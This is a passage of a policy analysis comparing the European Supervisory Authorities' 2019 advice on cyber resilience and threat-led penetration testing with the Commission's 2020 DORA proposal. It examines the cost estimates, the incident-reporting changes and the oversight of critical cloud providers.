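The best evidence that firms valued the tests also came from the Netherlands. About 30 Dutch institutions voluntarily paid a third of the cost of DNB's central team, and in mid-2018 they agreed to extend the programme for another three years. This is more persuasive than a favourable survey answer because the firms were spending their own money. But it shows the value of a national programme to large firms, and is weaker evidence of what an EU framework would add. Much of the published account comes from people close to the programme. Kleijmeer, who co-wrote both of the 2019 papers on red team testing cited here, was a DNB official.

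### Worth having, but not yet

From this evidence, the European Supervisory Authorities concluded in principle that the added value of a common framework "would outweigh the cost" of developing and running it, particularly if authorities could rely on one another's tests. They admitted that the costs, and especially the benefits, were hard to quantify, and recommended a fuller analysis once there was a design to assess.

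It was also uncertain how far authorities would accept one another's tests. Dutch firms told the ESAs that they were already avoiding costs because several jurisdictions recognised their results. But Kleijmeer and colleagues, who looked at schemes inside and outside the EU, found in November 2019 that authorities still had no formal arrangement for recognising tests done under another jurisdiction's framework. Most authorities were willing to consider recognising such tests if the foreign requirements matched their own. TIBER-EU made such a match more likely within the EU, but it was voluntary, so no authority had to join.

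The ESAs called a specific framework premature because cyber maturity varied widely between and within sectors. Insurance, for example, had less detailed cybersecurity rules than banking and a wider range of firm sizes.

The ESAs proposed to proceed in stages. In the short term, supervisors and firms would work towards a common minimum of cyber resilience, in proportion to each firm's needs. The Commission would also consider helping the ESAs and other authorities to set up a voluntary EU framework for threat-led penetration testing, building on existing schemes. In the long term, the ESAs or other authorities might coordinate tests of the most critical firms, but only once the authorities had agreed on the framework and settled the practical questions, and the firms' cyber resilience was mature enough. The ESAs asked for an explicit basis in EU law for the framework, and a mandate to work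 with other authorities on guidance for each sector.

This plan largely reconciles the two conclusions. A voluntary framework can start before every firm is ready, since less mature firms can stay out while the authorities gain experience. But differences in maturity were a weaker reason for delay than the ESAs suggested, and the unresolved design questions were a better one. The Commission had asked about significant firms, and the ESAs wrote that many of the main insurers were more mature than the rest of their sector. EIOPA was planning pilot discussions on testing with the supervisors of the more mature insurance groups. The ESAs also gave no measurements of maturity and did not say what level would be sufficient.

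A voluntary EU framework, TIBER-EU, already existed. The ESAs accepted that it could serve as the common framework but declined to express a preference. The ECB's Governing Council had approved TIBER-EU, but no EU legislation supported it. The legal basis the ESAs requested would have filled that gap, whichever framework the authorities chose.

### "Advised against" or "advocate"?

Some news reports presented the advice as a rejection of a common testing framework. Finextra reported in *European regulators advise against one-size-fits-all cybersecurity policy* that the ESAs had advised against one "at least in the short term", though it also mentioned the voluntary framework. XBRL International's *EU Advise Against Single Cyber-Security Framework* (2019) left out the plan for coordinated tests and described the voluntary framework as a way for countries and sectors to focus on their own needs.

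Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, read the same document as an endorsement. In *Focus on cyber resilience* (2019), it reported that the ESAs "advocate" a TLPT framework for significant firms, and welcomed the idea. BaFin had an interest in this reading because it was helping to prepare a German version of TIBER-EU at the time, but its reading was closer to the text. The ESAs declined to commit to a specific framework immediately, but they asked the Commission for the legal basis to build one. Finextra's qualification about the short term is therefore fair, but its headline and XBRL International's are misleading.

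Finextra also quoted Lorraine Johnston of the law firm Ashurst, who welcomed much of the advice but said it had a "glaring" omission because it did not cover how boards should govern ICT and cyber resilience. In the testing advice, the ESAs counted boards' attention as a benefit of TLPT but proposed no duties for directors. Other coverage mostly left out testing. Bloomberg's report, *Cloud Computing Leaves Banks Exposed to Risks, EU Regulators Say* (Brush, 2019), opened with the financial sector's dependence on a few cloud companies, a subject of the ICT risk advice.

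### The questions left open

The Commission had asked only about costs and benefits, so the European Supervisory Authorities left the design of a framework for later work. They listed a number of questions that it would have to answer:

- which firms count as "significant", given that a small firm may provide a critical service;
- how mature a firm should be before it takes a test;
- whether testers and intelligence companies need certification;
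- how to divide the work between national supervisors, central banks, the ESAs and other EU bodies;
- whether authorities should use the results only to help firms improve, or also to supervise them;
- who is liable if a test harms a third party, and whether the law allows testers to monitor employees or break into systems;
- what information authorities may share, and how to test firms that operate across borders;
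- whether tests should be voluntary or compulsory.

Whether tests are voluntary or compulsory affects many of the other answers. In DNB's experience, voluntary tests work better because firms that trust the organisers are more willing to expose their weaknesses. Kleijmeer and colleagues warned that authorities new to red team testing might treat it as a pass-or-fail exam, which would make it less effective. But under a voluntary scheme, a critical firm can decline to take part even though its failure would harm others.

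The ESAs recommended a voluntary framework for the short term and did not say whether tests should become compulsory later. EU lawmakers made them compulsory for selected firms through DORA. The central banks revised TIBER-EU to match DORA, as the ECB announced in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). In the Netherlands, DNB still offers voluntary TIBER tests to firms that do not meet DORA's criteria.

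## How far did the DORA proposal follow the advice?

The Commission's 2020 proposal for DORA covered every main subject of the advice: basic rules on ICT risk, incident reporting, advanced testing and outside technology suppliers. It differed most on method. The ESAs had mainly wanted changes to each sector's laws and a voluntary start to threat-led testing, whereas the Commission proposed one regulation for the whole of finance and compulsory tests for selected firms. The Commission argued for the single regulation at some length but hardly explained the change on testing, and its estimates of what testing would cost and save are based on very few firms.

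### From the advice to the proposal

The Commission began its public work on 19 December 2019, eight months after the advice, when it published an inception impact assessment, which outlines a problem and the possible responses, and opened a public consultation. Only two respondents commented on the assessment, but the consultation drew 101 responses before it closed on 19 March 2020. Almost all respondents to the consultation agreed that every financial firm should have a framework for managing ICT risk, and an overwhelming majority supported oversight of critical technology providers. Most wanted lighter duties for smaller firms, but a few disagreed, arguing that attackers could use a small firm as the easiest way in.

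The Commission's financial services department finished a draft impact assessment in April 2020, and the Commission adopted the proposal on 24 September, in a package that also included rules on crypto-assets. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) states that the new law "responds to the 2019 Joint technical advice" of the ESAs and that its ICT risk management requirements are in line with that advice.

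The Commission summarised the advice loosely, saying that the ESAs had recommended "an EU sector-specific initiative". EU cybersecurity law treats finance as a whole as a sector, alongside energy or transport, so the phrase fits a single act for all of finance. But the ESAs had made separate recommendations for banking, insurance and securities law. The phrase covers that approach too, so it obscures the largest difference between the two.

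### The Scrutiny Board's objection

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments before proposals go forward, noticed the difference. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2020), dated 29 May, gave the draft a "positive with reservations" verdict, which meant the department could proceed after correcting several significant shortcomings. One was that the draft "does not adequately account for advice from the European supervisory agencies". The draft also did not explain how and why the preferred option departed from that advice.

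The Board wanted the department to discuss whether to revise sectoral laws or write a new cross-sector act. It suggested including sectoral revision among the options, even if only to reject it with reasons. It also asked why differences in digital risk across the financial sector did not justify separate treatment, and whether any element of a rejected option would work better than its counterpart in the preferred one. It told the department to avoid language that sounded alarmist or argued for a particular course.

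The department answered in the final European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020). It stated that it had revised the text to explain how far the initiative took the advice into account. But it did not add the option the Board had suggested. The final report compares four courses of action:

- leaving the law as it was;
- making firms hold more capital against ICT losses (option 1);
- a digital operational resilience act (option 2);
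- the same kind of act with a new EU authority to supervise critical providers (option 3).

The Commission gave the four options scores of 0, 2, 8 and 6 for effectiveness, efficiency and coherence with other EU law, and chose option 2. It did not score the approach closest to the ESAs' advice.

The European Commission used the advice to argue against the capital option, noting that the ESAs had asked for better risk management, not larger financial reserves. It then described option 2 as in line with the advice on all four subjects. That is accurate for the basic requirements on ICT risk. On incident reporting, it is wrong in one important respect, because the Commission planned to delete existing reporting rules across financial law and the ESAs had advised against removing any. On testing, the Commission agreed with the ESAs that only significant firms should face the most advanced tests,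 but it did not mention that the ESAs had proposed a voluntary framework.

### Why one regulation

The Commission did not assess sectoral amendments as an option, but it gave reasons for preferring a single act. Duties to report incidents were spread across several laws and supervisors' own schemes, so the Commission expected reviews of individual laws to bring little or no benefit. A single act would also help companies with several licences. A company may be licensed as a bank, an investment firm and a payment institution, with a different supervisor for each licence, and would otherwise have to apply several sets of rules to the same computers.

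The European Commission also justified choosing a directly applicable regulation over a directive by noting that many earlier measures were directives that set only minimum standards, and that governments had added their own requirements to them.

This last reason is the strongest reply to the ESAs. The banking, payments and insurance laws they had examined were directives, so even identical new articles in all three would have passed through 27 national legislatures. The argument about individual reviews is weaker, because lawmakers could have amended all the laws together, using common wording, rather than piecemeal. The Commission also proposed a companion directive that would amend eight existing directives at once. The sectoral laws therefore changed, as the ESAs had wanted, but largely so that they would refer to DORA.

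A single act also had to account for differences between firms. EIOPA had argued that insurers needed their own guidance, partly because an interruption usually does less damage at an insurer than at a bank. The Commission responded by making the requirements proportionate. It exempted the smallest firms, known as microenterprises, from duties such as complex governance arrangements and regular risk analyses of old systems, and it reserved threat-led tests for significant firms. These distinctions depend mainly on a firm's size and importance, so they only partly address EIOPA's point. A large life insurer and a large bank would still have much the same basic duties.

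The proposal covered about 22,000 firms, including the fund managers, rating agencies and trade repositories for which ESMA had found no specific cybersecurity requirements, as well as auditors, crowdfunding platforms and crypto-asset firms. The Commission left out the operators of payment systems, pending a further review, in part because central banks already had their own rules for some of them. The proposal also made each firm's management body fully responsible for ICT risk, with duties to assign roles, approve plans and allocate money for investment and training. This filled the gap in the advice that the lawyer Lorraine Johnston had called "glaring".

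The main differences were these:

| | ESAs' advice, April 2019 | Commission's proposal, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Changes to banking, payments and securities laws; mainly guidelines for insurers | One regulation for most of finance, with a directive to adjust existing laws |
| Incident reporting | Keep every reporting duty, but align templates, terms and deadlines | One procedure and template for major ICT incidents; a study of a single EU hub |
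| Threat-led testing | A voluntary framework first, with coordinated tests possible later | Compulsory for significant, cyber-mature firms, with results recognised across the EU |
| Critical providers | Consider an oversight framework; responsible authority left open | One of the ESAs as lead overseer of each provider |

### Incident reporting

The European Commission wanted to end duplicate incident reporting. In its example, a large bank might have to report the same incident to its financial supervisor, to the national cybersecurity authority under the NIS Directive, and to the ECB's banking supervisors. Its subsidiary in another country might not have to tell the cybersecurity authority, because that country had applied the directive differently. Deadlines also varied. PSD2 allowed four hours, the central banks' TARGET2 payment system gave its users 48 hours, and the GDPR allowed 72 hours.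 The NIS Directive required only that incidents be reported without "undue delay".

Under the proposal, a firm would classify its ICT incidents by common criteria and report only the major ones. It would send its financial supervisor an initial, an intermediate and a final report, using a common template that the ESAs would develop. The supervisor would then pass the relevant details to the ESAs, the ECB and the national contact points under the NIS Directive.

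The DORA proposal adopted the ESAs' idea of common templates for incident reports and went further. The ESAs had suggested only exploring how authorities might share reports, whereas the Commission made sharing a duty, which moved much of the work of informing other authorities from the firm to its supervisor. The proposal did not change GDPR notifications, because they serve a different purpose, so a bank that lost customers' personal data in a major incident would still have to make two reports.

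The Commission asked the ESAs, the ECB and the cybersecurity agency ENISA to study whether one EU hub could receive all reports of major incidents in finance, but it did not propose creating one.

### Compulsory tests

The European Commission proposed that all firms test their ICT systems but only some undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT). National authorities would select firms that were both significant and cyber mature, using criteria that the ESAs would develop further. Other EU countries would recognise the results.

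The ESAs had given uneven maturity as their main reason for waiting. The Commission made maturity a condition for selection, which allowed testing to start at the stronger firms while the rest caught up. This fits the Commission's original 2018 question, which concerned only significant firms. However, a significant firm with poor defences would escape the most demanding test, even though its failure could do great harm. The basic testing and risk management rules would have to bring such a firm up to standard first.

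The Commission did not explain directly why the tests should be compulsory. It came closest when it predicted that, without new law, voluntary schemes would remain patchy and firms beyond banking and market infrastructure would be unlikely to adopt them on a meaningful scale. An overwhelming majority of respondents to the consultation also favoured advanced testing for significant firms. Neither point addresses the Dutch central bank's experience that firms reveal their weaknesses more readily when they take part by choice.

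The European Commission also dropped the ESAs' long-term idea of coordinated tests for the most critical firms. It placed coordinated testing by the ESAs in option 3, together with the new supervisory authority, compulsory sharing of threat information, and the removal of finance from the NIS Directive, and then rejected the whole option. It acknowledged that coordinated tests would give more consistent results, but expected difficulties with the ESAs' role and with the concentration of expertise among a few outside testers. Because the Commission scored the package as a whole, readers cannot tell how coordinated testing would have scored on its own, which is the kind of comparison the Scrutiny Board had asked for.

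### Who should oversee the cloud companies?

Oversight of critical third-party providers was the ESAs' least developed proposal, but it became one of the most detailed parts of DORA. The ESAs had not said which authority should do it, and the Commission gave the job to the ESAs themselves. One of the three would act as lead overseer for each critical provider. The Joint Committee would coordinate their work, and a subcommittee called the Oversight Forum would prepare decisions and recommendations.

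The Commission also proposed minimum terms for contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers. A contract would have to specify where the supplier processes data, the level of service it guarantees, and how the firm can inspect the supplier, end the agreement and move elsewhere. Firms had complained in the consultation that they could not obtain such terms from very large suppliers. A legal minimum would strengthen the firms' position, since every financial customer in the EU would have to ask for the same terms.

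A new EU authority could have supervised the providers more fully. The European Commission accepted that this would be effective but rejected the idea, chiefly because cloud companies also serve hospitals, energy firms and telecoms operators. If each sector created its own supervisor, a provider would face many different regimes. The Commission also considered a new authority too expensive during the pandemic.

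The Commission's cost comparison is less convincing. Using earlier estimates for similar supervisory work, it calculated that new powers for one authority would cost €5.5 million and require about 22 full-time staff. It then tripled both figures to cover all three ESAs, which came to €16.5 million and 66 staff. But option 3 involved one new authority, not new powers for three existing ones. A new body would have needed its own premises and management, so €5.5 million may be too low, but the Commission did not explain why it tripled the figures.

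For its own plan, the European Commission budgeted 18 additional staff, six at each ESA. It estimated the total cost at about €30 million from 2022 to 2027 and expected providers' fees to cover the cost of oversight.

### The cost and savings estimates

The ESAs had recommended a fuller analysis of the costs and benefits of testing once there was a design to assess. The impact assessment was the obvious place for this analysis, but the Commission reused one of the weakest figures in the testing advice. Three respondents to the EBA's survey had put their overall testing costs at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of their ICT budgets, and the ESAs had warned that the survey was not representative. The draft cost table attached to the opinion of the Commission's Scrutiny Board gives the same range as the estimated cost of threat-led tests in general. The Commission kept the range in the final version and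 attributed it to the ESAs, without mentioning the three respondents or the warning.

The Commission calculated its total of €25 million to €50 million by multiplying a price of €250,000 to €500,000 per test by 100 newly tested firms, without using the percentage. In the main text, it attributed the price to "respondents" to the consultation, but its summary of the consultation attributes it to a single respondent. To arrive at 100 firms, the Commission assumed that about 1 per cent of the roughly 21,000 firms in the EU were significant and that half of those already took such tests.

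The Commission's two estimates of testing costs, a share of the IT budget and a price per test, are also hard to reconcile for the largest banks. The Commission put the combined annual IT budget of six of them at about €24 billion, an average of €4 billion each. At 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of that budget, testing would cost such a bank €4 million to €12 million, many times the price of one test. The percentage may include staff time and several tests, and the price may cover only a single exercise, but the Commission did not explain the difference.

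The Commission's estimate of the savings from mutual recognition was inconsistent. In the draft table, each cross-border institution would save €250,000 to €1 million, and 44 banking groups would together save €11 million to €88 million. But 44 times €1 million is €44 million. The main text of the final report gives the upper figure for each institution as €2 million, which does produce €88 million, so the mistake was in the saving per institution, not the total. The Commission assumed that a group facing two to five similar tests would need only one, and so would avoid one to four tests at €250,000 to €500,000 each. The summary table in the final report's annex still gives €1 million.

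Even with the arithmetic corrected, €88 million is an extreme case. It requires all 44 groups to face five tests at the highest price, but the most any bank in the EBA's survey expected from EU authorities was three a year. The range of estimated savings overlaps with the €25 million to €50 million cost of testing more firms, so testing could produce a net saving or a net cost. The savings would go to cross-border groups, and the new costs would fall on firms that had not been tested before.

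For incident reporting, the Commission estimated that six large banks could save €29 million to €68 million by avoiding duplicate reports. It based the estimate on one respondent's statement that such reports cost about 2 per cent of its cybersecurity budget, but that respondent appears to have been a market infrastructure company rather than a bank.

The largest estimated benefit was a reduction in losses from cyber incidents, worth $200 million to $2.7 billion for the EU financial system. The Commission started from industry estimates of worldwide losses in 2018, took the EU's share of the world economy, and assumed that one-fifth of incidents occur in finance. The section it cited for that assumption gives one-fifth as finance's share of global IT spending, not of incidents. The Commission then assumed that DORA would prevent a tenth of the losses. It could not estimate the total for the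 largest cost, which was bringing firms' systems up to the new standard. It estimated only that about 2,100 firms with low security spending might have to invest up to 5 per cent more of their IT budgets.

The European Commission acknowledged that firms were reluctant to disclose their cybersecurity spending and that financial supervisors received incident reports from only a few parts of the sector, so better figures may not have been available. Because its figures relied on assumptions for the main benefit and left out the main cost, the case for DORA depended on the legal gaps and overlaps, much as the ESAs' case had.

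### From proposal to law

In a joint letter in February 2021, the ESAs supported the proposal and called for adequate powers and resources for their new tasks. The Parliament and the Council kept the choice of a single regulation, adopting DORA in December 2022 as Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, with a companion directive. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025.

A single reporting point has taken longer. The ESAs published the study of an EU hub in January 2025. That November, the Commission proposed a wider single entry point, run by ENISA, through which firms could report incidents under DORA, the GDPR and other EU laws.

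Firms that authorities select must now by law carry out threat-led testing, normally at least once every three years. The detailed technical standards, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190, took effect in July 2025 and follow the TIBER-EU model.

Oversight of critical providers has also begun. In November 2025 the ESAs designated the first 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
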